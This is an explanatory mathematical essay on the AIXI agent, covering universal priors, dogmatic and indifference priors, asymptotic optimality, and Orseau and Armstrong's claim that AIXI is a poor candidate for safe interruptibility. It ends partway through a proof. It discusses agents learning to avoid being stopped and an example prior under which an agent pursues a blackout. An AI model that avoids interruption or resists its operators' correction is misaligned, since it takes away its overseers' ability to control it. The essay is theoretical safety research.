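# Why AIXI, the universal Bayesian agent, is a poor candidate for safe interruption

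## What is AIXI, and in what sense is it optimal?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Hutter asked how such an agent should act if it knows nothing about its surroundings except that some computer program could simulate them. His agent starts with a degree of belief in every such program, revises those beliefs by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists use it as a standard of comparison for agents that computers can run and as a test case for claims about very capable agents.

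In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked which learning agents people can repeatedly stop without teaching them to avoid the stop button. Roughly, they call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not keep it from learning to do its original task as well as possible. In one short paragraph, they conclude that AIXI is "not a good candidate for asymptotic safe interruptibility", where "asymptotic" means that only long-run behaviour counts. They give two reasons. AIXI's optimality depends entirely on its own prior and posterior beliefs, and AIXI does not explore enough to end up acting well in every computable environment. They present their conclusion as a consequence of these two points but do not prove that it follows.

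Whether the step holds depends on what exactly AIXI is optimal at, and for that one needs the definitions.

### The agent, the environment and the value of a policy

At each time step t, an agent outputs an action a, and its environment returns a percept e, which consists of an observation o and a reward r between 0 and 1. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and the data packets it sends over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the history, h. A policy, π, is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each action, after any history. An environment gives a probability for each possible percept after any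 history and action. The letter μ stands for the true environment and ν for any candidate.

This very permissive model allows the next percept to depend on everything that has happened since the first step, and it allows the environment to contain traps, regions of low reward from which no policy can escape. Most work on reinforcement learning assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next percept depends only on the last percept and the last action, and much of it also assumes that the agent can always get back to where it was. The model is restrictive, however, in that the agent affects the environment only through actions and the environment affects the agent only through percepts. Leike points out that this "dualistic" picture fits a program that plays chess or Go but not a machine whose own computation is part of the physical world it acts on.

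Since an endless sum of rewards can be infinite, the agent gives later rewards less weight. The most common scheme, geometric discounting, multiplies the weight by a constant γ, somewhere between 0 and 1, at every step. The value of policy π in environment ν after history h is then the expected discounted reward from that point on:

V(π, ν, h) = (1 − γ) · E[ rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + … ]

The expectation E is over the futures that π and ν can produce together after h. The factor (1 − γ) keeps the value between 0 and 1. Orseau and Armstrong leave it out, so their values can reach 1/(1 − γ). A policy is optimal in ν if no other policy has a higher value there after any history.

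Discounting gives the agent an effective horizon, the number of future steps that carry nearly all the weight. If "nearly all" means 99 per cent, the effective horizon is 44 steps for γ = 0.9 and 459 steps for γ = 0.99, and whatever happens after that changes the value by at most 0.01. Under geometric discounting, the horizon stays the same throughout the agent's life. Other schemes let it grow. If the reward at step t has weight 1/t², an agent at step t looks about 99t steps ahead, so it becomes more patient with age. This difference matters for exploration, because an agent with γ = 0.99 that gives up some reward to try something new has about 459 steps to make up the loss, however long it keeps running.

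### A belief in every program

If the agent knew μ, it would only have to plan. It does not, so it needs a way to spread its belief over candidates, and AIXI takes this from the work of Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed a general method for predicting sequences of symbols. Solomonoff treated every program as a hypothesis about where the data come from and let a program's weight halve with each extra bit of length. For environments, let K(ν) be the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν on some fixed universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The starting weight of ν is then

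w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

so an environment with a 10-bit program starts with weight 1/1024, and one with a 20-bit program with about a millionth. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe this as a combination of two old maxims: Occam's razor, which favours simple explanations, and a principle of Epicurus, which tells us to keep every explanation that fits the observations. The second maxim is why no weight is zero. Any set of starting weights that gives every computable environment a weight above zero, and whose total does not exceed 1, counts as a universal prior. The weights 2^(−K) are the standard choice, though they still depend on which universal machine one picks.

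The weighted average of all the candidates is the universal mixture, ξ. It predicts the next percept by letting every environment vote in proportion to its current weight:

ξ(e | h, a) = sum over all ν of w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a)

Once the percept e has arrived, Bayes' rule adjusts the weights:

new weight of ν = w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a)

An environment gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. If it gave the percept zero probability, its weight drops to zero and stays there.

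Some programs run forever without producing the next percept, so Hutter's class of candidate environments also includes environments whose probabilities add up to less than 1. Leike and Hutter (2015) remark in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies, but their results don't depend on this interpretation.

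AIXI is a policy with the highest possible value in ξ. Written as a recursion for geometric discounting, the highest value available after history h is

best(h) = max over a of: sum over e of ξ(e | h, a) · [ (1 − γ)·r + γ·best(h, a, e) ]

and AIXI takes an action that attains the maximum. If several do, the definition does not settle which one. The agent in effect works through the tree of everything that could happen, averaging over percepts and choosing the best action at each of its own turns. The history grows along each branch of the tree, so the weights inside ξ change along each branch as well. The plan therefore takes account of what each action would teach the agent. AIXI does explore, and it does so whenever the expected gain in later reward, by its own reckoning, exceeds the cost.

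AIXI is not computable. No program can work out K(ν) in general, and planning makes the problem harder. Leike proves that AIXI is not even limit computable, which means that no program can produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settles on the right one. Such a program does exist for policies whose value is within a small margin ε of AIXI's, but there is no way to tell when its guesses have settled.

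### An example with two levers

To illustrate the definition, suppose there are only two possible environments, A and B, instead of infinitely many. In each, the agent can pull a left or a right lever, and each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. The shortest program for A has 2 bits and the shortest for B has 3, so their raw weights are 1/4 and 1/8. Since there are no other candidates, we can rescale these to 2/3 and 1/3.

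| | Starting weight | Chance that left pays | Chance that right pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 2/3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Environment B | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If the agent cares only about the next reward (γ = 0), the expected reward is 2/3 · 0.8 + 1/3 · 0.2 = 0.6 for the left lever and 2/3 · 0.4 + 1/3 · 0.9 ≈ 0.567 for the right, so the agent pulls left.

Suppose the left lever gives no reward. That outcome had probability 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B, so its probability under the mixture was 2/3 · 0.2 + 1/3 · 0.8 = 0.4. The new weight of A is (2/3 · 0.2)/0.4 = 1/3, and the new weight of B is (1/3 · 0.8)/0.4 = 2/3, so the two weights have swapped after one pull. The left lever now has an expected reward of 0.4 and the right lever about 0.733, so the agent switches to the right.

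Now suppose the agent plans both pulls from the start and counts the two rewards equally. If it pulls left first, it expects 0.6 from that pull. If the pull pays, the weight of A rises to 8/9, and the best second pull is left again, with an expected reward of 0.733. If it doesn't pay, the best second pull is right, and the expected reward is coincidentally also 0.733. The expected total is therefore 1.333. An agent that ignored the first outcome and pulled left twice would expect only 1.2, so using the first outcome to choose the second pull adds 0.133. Starting with the right lever gives an expected total of about 1.27, so the agent still starts with the left.

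### Three results in AIXI's favour

The first result is that AIXI has the highest average value over all environments when the average is weighted by AIXI's own prior. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They formalized the Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy as the sum, over all environments ν, of w(ν) times the policy's value in ν at the start. This sum equals the policy's value in the mixture ξ, which AIXI maximizes by definition, so AIXI has maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence. Hutter's own term is balanced Pareto optimality, which means that if any other policy replaces AIXI, the weighted losses across environments are at least as large as the weighted gains. Leike shows that the two properties are equivalent, and both amount to Bayes optimality, which means earning the highest expected discounted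 reward as judged by the agent's own prior and posterior.

In the lever example, with one reward at stake, pulling left rather than right gains 0.4 if A is true and loses 0.7 if B is true. Weighted by 2/3 and 1/3, the gain is about 0.267 and the loss about 0.233, so left is slightly better. An observer who started with equal weights would have called left the wrong choice. This is the dependence on the prior that Orseau and Armstrong have in mind. The theorem is correct, but its result was almost inevitable because it evaluates AIXI using the same weights that AIXI used to choose its actions.

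A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and strictly better in at least one. This definition does not involve weights. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. Because every environment has a weight above zero, a policy that did at least as well as AIXI everywhere and better somewhere would have a higher weighted sum, but AIXI already has the highest possible. However, the condition is very easy to meet. Both levers in the example meet it, since left is better in A and right is better in B. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

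That leaves a result about learning, and it is the most substantial of the three. Let any policy π interact with the true environment μ, and let μ be one of the candidates. Then, with probability 1, the gap between the value that the mixture assigns to π and the value that π really has goes to zero:

V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0 as the history h grows

The mixture ξ contains μ with weight w(μ), so it gives any sequence of percepts at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. For an environment with a 20-bit program, that factor is about one millionth. If ξ kept making detectably wrong predictions, its probability for the actual data would shrink towards zero relative to μ's, which this lower bound rules out. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the general theorem that the mixture's forecast of the entire future, not just of the next step, converges to the true forecast.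 A policy's value averages a quantity between 0 and 1 over those futures, so it converges too. Meulemans and colleagues note that the total prediction loss has a bound proportional to the logarithm of 1/w(μ), which for the standard prior is K(μ). The bound is therefore lower for simpler environments.

The theorem is strong because it doesn't assume that the environment is Markov, that the agent can revisit old situations, or that the environment behaves the same way over time. It does require μ to be among the candidates. Leike defends this as a weak assumption, since current physics gives no sign that the universe is uncomputable. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the assumption fails in a world that contains a second AIXI. AIXI is itself uncomputable, so such a world lies outside the class and the guarantee doesn't apply.

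Another limit matters more for interruption. The same policy π appears on both sides of the formula, so the theorem shows only that AIXI comes to predict the results of actions it takes, and does not extend to actions it never takes. Researchers call this on-policy learning, because the agent learns the value of the policy it follows. AIXI can predict these results perfectly and still behave poorly, because some other policy may have a much higher value in μ. If the mixture underrates that policy, AIXI may never follow it and so never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake.

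Suppose instead that the left lever gives a reward with probability 0.6 in both environments and the right lever is unchanged. The right lever still has an expected reward of 0.567, so an agent that cares only about the next reward pulls left. A and B assign the same probability to each outcome of that pull, so the weights stay at 2/3 and 1/3 even after a million pulls. The agent's forecast for the left lever is exactly right from the first step, but if B is the true environment, the agent forgoes an expected reward of 0.3 per step forever.

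A more patient agent would escape this situation. Each pull of the right lever loses about 0.03 in expectation, and a few pulls could uncover an extra 0.3 per step for a long time. But patience is not always enough. Suppose we add an environment C in which the left lever again pays with probability 0.6, while a single pull of the right lever pays nothing and ends all reward for good. We give C a weight of 1/5 and shrink A and B in proportion, to 8/15 and 4/15. Even if one pull of the right lever revealed the true environment without losing any reward in A or B, the agent could then expect at most 0.6 per step in A, 0.9 in B and 0 in C. The weighted average is 0.56, less than the 0.6 it expects from the left lever. So the agent never pulls the right lever, whatever its discount factor, and since A, B and C agree about the left lever, nothing it observes will ever reduce the weight of C.

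## How far does AIXI's behaviour depend on its prior?

The weight of 1/5 on environment C, where one pull of the right lever ends all reward, was an arbitrary choice. Suppose C has weight w instead, and A and B share the rest in the ratio two to one. An agent that could learn the truth immediately would then expect 0.7 · (1 − w) per step, compared with 0.6 for pulling left forever. So a sufficiently patient agent tries the right lever if w is below 1/7 and never pulls it if w is above 1/7. A universal prior must give C some weight, but that weight can be a millionth or nine tenths. Two agents that both satisfy the definition of AIXI can therefore behave in opposite ways throughout their lifetimes.

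Under the standard weights 2^(−K), w depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, because the machine determines the length of the shortest program for C. Theorists long considered this choice minor, and for prediction they had good reason.

### Why the choice of machine hardly matters for prediction

Any universal machine can run the programs of any other if it first receives an interpreter, a fixed piece of code that translates between the two. By the invariance theorem, if the interpreters between two machines have at most c bits, switching machines changes the length of any environment's shortest program by at most c bits. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives from this that, once the prior's weights add up to 1 on both machines, no weight differs between them by more than a factor of 4^c. That factor can be large (about a million for c = 10), and the paper's guarantees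 contain constants exponential in the length of the interpreter.

However, switching machines adds few mistakes. Suppose a predictor that uses Solomonoff's prior guesses the bits of a computable sequence x one at a time and sees the right answer after each guess. Over an infinite run, it makes at most a fixed multiple of K(x) wrong guesses, where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Switching machines adds at most c to K(x), so it raises this bound by at most a fixed multiple of c.

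Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example, in which s is the result of a million coin tosses. On a plain universal machine, a random program prints s with probability about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints s if its input is 0, and if the input starts with 1, it runs the rest on the plain machine. This machine is also universal, but a random program prints s on it with probability above one half. A predictor built on it will start by predicting s. If the data are different, the predictor guesses wrong at the first bit that departs from s and permanently rules out the hypothesis that the data are s. After that, it predicts as well as if it had used the plain machine all along.

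*Realism about the external world* (2026) describes how such results led researchers in algorithmic information theory to call the choice of machine largely insignificant and to prove theorems that hold for every universal machine.

The predictor recovers from a biased prior because the next bit arrives whatever it guessed, and each bit tests every hypothesis about the data. But a hypothesis such as C can keep AIXI from taking the action that would test that hypothesis. A bias that would cause a predictor to make a few mistakes can therefore last forever in an agent. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI, and they construct two universal priors that show how badly it can perform.

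### The indifference prior

The simpler of the two constructions needs an agent with a finite lifetime, which cares only about the first m steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. Take an ordinary universal machine U and build a new machine whose programs start with m extra bits. The new machine runs the rest of the program on U, but at step t it flips the agent's action if the t-th extra bit is 1. It is still universal, since putting m zeros in front of any program for U makes it run exactly as it would on U.

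All 2^m settings of the extra bits have the same weight. Whatever the agent does, it therefore expects the action that reaches the environment to be a fair coin toss, and earlier tosses do not help it predict the next one. The percepts of the first m steps do not depend on its actions. Every policy has the same value, so every policy is optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

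Leike and Hutter admit that this machine is artificial, because it has no program shorter than m bits and a longer agent lifetime requires a new machine. They also note that predictors have a similar weakness, since a bound of K(x) mistakes does not limit errors on the first m bits if the shortest program is longer than m bits. The indifference prior alone would thus show only that AIXI, like a predictor, can be useless for a limited time.

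### The dogmatic prior

The second construction has no such time limit. For any computable policy π, however foolish, Leike and Hutter build a universal prior under which AIXI follows π as long as it expects π to earn more than a tiny amount of reward.

Let ξ be any universal mixture and ε a small positive number. Define a punishing environment ρ as follows. As long as the agent does what π would do, ρ gives every percept the same probability as ξ does. From the agent's first departure from π, ρ gives an empty observation and reward 0 forever. Then mix the two:

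ξ′ = ½ · ρ + (ε/2) · ξ

ξ′ is a legitimate universal mixture. The two weights add up to less than 1, which the definition allows, and every computable environment still has a weight above zero because ξ is part of ξ′. The environment ρ is admissible because a program that can compute π and approximate ξ can also approximate ρ.

Now suppose the agent has followed π so far. Then ρ and ξ give the same probability p to everything it has seen, and by Bayes' rule

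weight of ρ = ½·p / (½·p + (ε/2)·p) = 1/(1 + ε)

The p cancels, so the weight is the same at every step. For ε = 0.01, the weight is about 0.99, and ξ has the remaining 0.0099.

It remains to compare the agent's options after such a history h:

- If it keeps following π, it expects the same reward from ρ as from ξ, so the value of this option is V(π, ξ, h).
- If it departs from π, it gets 0 in ρ and at most 1 in ξ, so the value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

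Whenever V(π, ξ, h) is greater than ε, π's next action is the only optimal one. With ε = 0.01, departing from π is worth at most about 0.0099 on a scale from 0 to 1, so AIXI follows π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

AIXI can learn how little π earns and still follow it. The theorem from the previous section still holds, so AIXI's estimate of what π earns converges to the truth. If π really earns 0.3 per step, the estimate settles near 0.3, which is thirty times the threshold, and AIXI stays with π. Someone who controls the rewards could try withholding them until AIXI's expectations fall low enough for it to leave π. But if ε is one in a million, an occasional stray reward would be enough to keep AIXI following π.

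The proof uses the fact that Hutter's class of environments contains the mixture ξ itself, but Leike showed in his thesis that the argument works without this. He pairs each environment with a copy that behaves identically as long as the agent follows π and punishes it if it deviates, then puts nearly all the prior weight on the copies. Leike and Hutter point out that any Bayesian agent whose candidate environments react to its actions has the same weakness if its prior can be reweighted freely. They note an exception for Markov decision processes in which the agent can always return to a state it has left and its horizon grows without limit.

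### Imitation, and the score near the minimum

AIXI can therefore imitate almost any other agent. With γ = 0.99, nothing an agent does after the first 459 steps can change its value by more than 0.01. There are finitely many histories of that length, and ξ expects some reward from π after each of them, so one can set ε below the smallest of these expectations. AIXI then copies π for 459 steps, and its value at the start is within 0.01 of π's in every environment, including uncomputable ones. For an agent with a finite lifetime the match is exact, so every policy is the behaviour of AIXI under some universal prior.

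Leike and Hutter apply this to sequence prediction, the task at which Solomonoff's method excels. An agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 otherwise. Suppose the sequence consists only of ones, and the policy π repeats the answers 1, 0, 0, so that it is right a third of the time. If AIXI has a prior that is dogmatic about π, with ε small enough, it gives the same answers and averages 1/3 per step, while an agent that tosses a coin averages 1/2. AIXI sees the outcomes, and its forecasts of the next bit become excellent. But it keeps giving answers it expects to be wrong, because it assigns a 99 per cent probability (for ε = 0.01) to losing all future reward if it gives the right one.

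The same construction undermines Legg-Hutter intelligence as a measure. An agent that minimises expected reward gets the lowest possible score. This agent isn't computable, but a computable policy can get arbitrarily close to its score by storing enough of the agent's first actions in a table. If AIXI's prior is dogmatic about that policy, AIXI scores close to the minimum when measured with the original prior ξ.

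AIXI can also score badly if it stays the same and the measure used to score it changes. If the measure puts nearly all its weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever, AIXI scores nearly 0 and the best policy nearly 1. And for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, and any ε > 0, some universal prior puts the policy within ε of the top score.

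In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter already conceded that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine, but they also listed independence from subjective criteria among the measure's merits. The later results, which Hutter co-authored, contradict the second claim. If the agent and the examiner use different priors, AIXI's score can be anything between the lowest possible and the highest.

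### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Pareto optimality does not depend on the prior, but it excludes no policy at all. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction.

No policy does at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. A rival that did better somewhere would have to choose a different action from π after some history that both can produce. For a shortest such history, there is an environment that first returns exactly the percepts of that history, then gives a reward of 1 at every step if the next action is the one π chooses, and 0 forever if it is any other. Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment" of π. Both policies collect the same rewards until their actions differ, so the rival does worse than π in this environment. With γ = 0.99 and the first difference at step 100, π is ahead by 0.99^99, or about 0.37.

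A program for the buddy environment only has to store one finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if π is not. The environment also needs only finitely many internal states, so the result holds for classes far smaller than the class of all computable environments. Leike later extended the proof to policies that choose at random. Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal is still true but gives no reason to prefer AIXI to an agent that always takes the same action.

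### Are the bad machines merely unnatural?

The natural reply is that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines should count as unnatural, and they hope the examples will help others find a natural one. But one needs a test that tells the two kinds apart. An obvious candidate is the length of the interpreters between the suspect machine and an ordinary machine U, and Leike and Hutter give upper bounds for both directions:

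| | Extra bits to run the bad machine on U | Extra bits to run U on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic prior | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |

For a lifetime of 1,000 steps, the bound for the indifference machine is 1,000 bits, so requiring short interpreters would probably rule it out. It would not rule out the dogmatic machine, which needs only 7 bits to run U when ε = 0.01 and 20 bits when ε is one in a million. The interpreter that runs the dogmatic machine on U has to describe π, which takes few bits if π is a simple rule such as "always pull the left lever". A change of machine that adds 7 bits to the complexity of a sequence may cause a predictor perhaps a handful of mistakes, but it can fix an agent's behaviour permanently. Requiring short interpreters also presupposes that we already have a good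 machine U to measure from.

Müller tried to do without such a starting point. In his example with the million coin tosses, the rigged machine needs only one bit to imitate the plain one, but the plain one needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one. This suggests that unnatural machines are those that are hard for others to imitate. Müller therefore studied a random walk over all universal machines. The walk can start at any of them. At each step, the current machine is fed a random bit, and what it does with the rest of its input defines the next machine. The walk only moves to machines that are themselves universal. If it spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, that share would measure the machine's naturalness without depending on the starting point.

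Müller proved that no such stable shares exist. He constructed an endless chain of universal machines in which the i-th leads to the next with probability 1 − 2^(−i). A walk that enters the chain stays on it forever with a probability of at least 0.288, so it may never return to where it was. Some restricted sets of machines do have stable shares, but relabelling the outputs of all the machines in any such set can give another set that is an equally good choice. He argues that any attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will face this ambiguity, since someone has to decide which strings stand for which things.

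Later proposals move the choice elsewhere. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that choosing a machine is equivalent to choosing a scheme for encoding programs. It suggests that a natural encoding is easier to argue for than a natural machine, but does not claim that this solves the problem. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that averaging over all universal machines yields the same class of priors, so the arbitrariness moves into the weights on the machines. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would settle on because it stands out, so that the hidden constants stay small. That is sensible for prediction, but small constants are not enough for an agent, as the 7 bits show.

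When computation is limited, two machines that always give the same outputs can still differ in their effects. Hutter defined AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI that follows only programs it can prove never overstate their own value. Leike describes a machine that, before running a program for k steps of interaction, spends k steps searching for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic, and would report an impossibly high value if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, and the machine behaves exactly like the ordinary one. But to prove that any program on this machine never overstates its value, AIXItl would have to prove that arithmetic is consistent, and Gödel showed that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. No program passes the check, so AIXItl never acts.

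Legg and Veness offer a little evidence for optimism in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), where they turned the intelligence measure into a practical test by drawing random programs from a simple universal machine. They call the dependence on the machine perhaps the measure's most worrying potential problem. Their test nevertheless gave sensible results on the first and only machine they tried, and small changes to the machine made no qualitative difference. They acknowledge that this is a single data point, and it concerns how the test scores simple agents, not how AIXI would act. A plain machine plausibly contains no rule as specific as "follow π or lose everything", but nobody has proved that AIXI explores sensibly on such a machine. Orseau's theorem that AIXI does not become optimal in every computable environment would also still hold on a natural machine.

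### Could a period of forced learning repair a bad prior?

If the problem is that AIXI never tries actions it expects to go badly, its operators could override its choices for an initial period, make it try a wide range of actions and let it update on the results. This works against the dogmatic prior described above. ρ assigns probability zero to any positive reward after a departure from π, so the first time a forced departure is followed by such a reward, ρ's weight drops to zero and AIXI is left with ξ.

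This remedy fails under a slightly different prior. Suppose the punishing environment behaves exactly like ξ for the first T steps, whatever the agent does, and punishes departures from π only after that. During a forced learning period of T steps, the agent sees nothing that distinguishes the two environments. The punishing one therefore still has weight 1/(1 + ε) when the period ends, and the rest of the proof applies as before. The program is longer only by the description of T, which is tiny for a round number like a million. So for any length of training, there is a universal prior under which training leaves that weight unchanged.

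The operators also can't force the agent to try actions they would never want it to take. Suppose the prior gives high weight to an environment that is like the real one, except that causing a nationwide blackout brings reward 1 forever. No acceptable training period can test this belief, which makes the agent reckless, whereas the dogmatic prior makes it timid. A forced learning phase can help if the prior is already fairly reasonable, because evidence then removes its remaining errors quickly. But the operators must still judge which priors are reasonable in order to know when the agent has trained for long enough.

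### AIXI as a standard of intelligence in 2026

In recent work, Meulemans and colleagues write that a bad universal prior can keep AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour, and they cite the dogmatic prior as a notable example.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say much less about this dependence in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mainly from Google DeepMind whose authors include Hutter, Legg and Orseau. The report uses the Legg-Hutter score to ground its informal definitions of human-level AI and superintelligence, and it places AIXI at the end of the scale, as the theoretical limit that real systems can only approach. It is careful to claim only that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward "under this prior". But it also calls the prior mathematically motivated rather than arbitrary, and says that AIXI implicitly solves the trade-off between exploring and collecting reward.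 Under a dogmatic prior, AIXI solves that trade-off by not exploring at all.

Genewein and colleagues raise the choice of machine in their report's discussion of shortcomings. They write that the choice is often considered irrelevant in the limit, because any universal machine can simulate any other with a constant overhead, but that it may matter in practice. The discussion does not mention dogmatic priors. The constant overhead makes the choice irrelevant in the limit for a predictor, but the machine's effect on an agent can persist even there, so the problem is not only a practical one.

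As a remedy, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. This could help for the same reason as forced learning, because the data includes the results of actions that the agent would not have tried by itself. However, as discussed elsewhere in this report, observing others can be insufficient for learning to make decisions. An observer may be unable to tell whether a result came from the action or from the circumstances that led the other person to choose it.

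## What is weak asymptotic optimality, and why does AIXI lack it?

Bayes optimality depends on AIXI's own prior, and Pareto optimality excludes no policy. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in each environment, it eventually acts as well as any agent could given its history so far. This definition avoids both problems, because it doesn't weight environments and only some agents meet it. Leike considers it the only notion of optimality for general reinforcement learning that is both objective and nontrivial. AIXI does not meet it under any universal prior, which is the second of the two reasons Orseau and Armstrong give for their judgement.

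### Three versions of the standard

Let h(t) be the history before step t, and let V*(μ, h) be the highest value that any policy has in μ after history h. The gap of a policy π at step t is

gap(t) = V*(μ, h(t)) − V(π, μ, h(t))

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a strong and a weak version of asymptotic optimality, and Leike also studies a version "in mean". Each version's condition must hold for every environment μ in the class.

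| Version | Condition | Mistakes it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | gap(t) → 0, with probability 1 | Only mistakes whose expected cost shrinks to nothing |
| Weak | (gap(1) + … + gap(n)) / n → 0, with probability 1 | Serious mistakes forever, in an ever smaller share of the steps |
| In mean | expected value of gap(t) → 0 | Serious mistakes forever, if their probability at step t goes to zero |

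Suppose the left lever always gives a reward of 1, the right lever always gives 0, and γ is 0.9. Leike considers a policy that pulls the right lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The reward at the current step carries a tenth of the total weight, so the policy's value is at least 0.1 below optimal at each of these steps. The gap starts to grow shortly before each one, because a policy's value includes its future mistakes. For example, the gap is 0.081 at step 1,022, 0.09 at step 1,023 and 0.1 at step 1,024, then practically zero until the next mistake approaches. Since the gap keeps returning to 0.1, the policy is not strongly asymptotically optimal.

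The policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, however. Each mistake adds less than 1 to the sum of all gaps. The policy makes 11 mistakes in the first 1,024 steps, so the average gap over those steps is at most about 0.011. It makes 21 mistakes in the first 1,048,576 steps, so the average gap over those is at most about 0.00002.

The policy does not meet the standard in mean, because it is deterministic and its expected gap is therefore its actual gap. Suppose instead that the agent pulls the right lever at step t with probability 1/t, and always follows each of these chance pulls with a second pull. The probability of a mistake at step t still goes to zero, so the agent meets the standard in mean. The chance pulls alone would not violate the strong version, because a policy's value averages over its own random choices, and a 1/t chance of losing a reward lowers that value by less and less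 as t grows. But after a chance pull the second pull is certain, so the gap is at least 0.1. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, this happens infinitely often with probability 1, and the agent fails the strong version. Strong asymptotic optimality implies the other two versions, but neither of those implies the other.

Lattimore and Hutter admit that the weak version looks somewhat arbitrary, since one could allow far fewer serious mistakes, for example only as many as the logarithm of the number of steps. They chose the weakest condition of this kind that they thought still made sense. They also proved that no deterministic agent with computable discounting is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, so AIXI is not unusual in failing the strong version. The weak version is the interesting test because some agents pass it under geometric discounting.

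### Why the comparison follows the agent's own history

The history h(t) in the formula is the one π has produced in μ. The definition compares the agent with the best any agent could do from that history onward, whatever actions led to it.

Without this allowance, no agent could meet the definition. Leike describes two environments in which the first action decides everything. In one, action α leads to reward 0 forever and action β to reward 1 forever, and in the other the effects are swapped. If we compared the agent with someone who had known the environment from the start, an agent that begins with α would have a permanent gap of 1 in the first environment, and an agent that begins with β would have one in the second. The gap along the agent's own history is zero after the first step in both cases, because nobody could do better after a wrong first action. The drawback is that an agent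 in a trap counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter point this out, as do Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

The standard is lenient because it ignores any finite number of early mistakes and the lasting damage they cause. An agent can fail the weak version only if, for a substantial share of its life, it does not take a clearly better option that is still open to it.

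### Why exploring stops paying

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some of them. Lattimore and Hutter call the result somewhat surprising, because researchers normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration against reward in a principled way. Bayesian agents do this by comparing the reward they expect to lose by exploring with the reward they expect to gain from what they learn, so they stop exploring if the expected gain becomes too small.

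This can happen even to an agent with sensible beliefs. Suppose the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever gives 0 at first, but at some step k it may switch permanently to giving 1. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the lever never switches, and probability 1/(2k(k + 1)) to a switch at step k, which is 1/4 for step 1, 1/12 for step 2, 1/24 for step 3, and so on. Every possible switching time has a probability above zero, and the probabilities, including the 1/2 for no switch, add up to 1.

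Now suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent pulls the right lever at step 200 and finds that it has not switched. The probability of a later switch is now 1/202, or about 0.005. Finding the better lever would raise the agent's value by at most 0.5, so the expected gain from all future attempts together is at most 0.0025. The first attempt would lower the agent's value by 0.005 if the lever has not switched, which is almost certain. The agent therefore never pulls the right lever again. If the lever switches at step 10,000, the agent loses 0.5 per step from then on.

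The lever could switch at infinitely many times, but the probabilities of those times must have a finite sum. So the probability left for late switches shrinks towards zero, while the value lost by checking stays the same. A more patient agent also stops checking eventually, but later. With γ = 0.9999, each attempt loses a hundredth as much value, and the agent stops checking permanently after its first unsuccessful attempt at or after step 10,000.

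In this example, an agent whose horizon grows without limit could keep checking, because one lost step matters less and less to it. The example also assumes particular beliefs, whereas Orseau's theorem requires neither those beliefs nor a bounded horizon.

### The proof

Leike restates the theorem with a short proof by contradiction. It uses an environment μ in which exploring loses the agent a lot of reward. The left lever always gives a reward of 1/2. The right lever gives no reward and also shuts off all reward for a while, after which everything is as before. If the agent pulls the right lever at step t, the shut-off lasts until only a fraction 1/t of the discount weight that remained at step t is left. For γ = 0.99, that is 459 steps at t = 100 and 1,375 steps at t = 1,000,000. If the horizon grows, so does the shut-off.

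Suppose AIXI acts in μ and pulls the right lever infinitely often.

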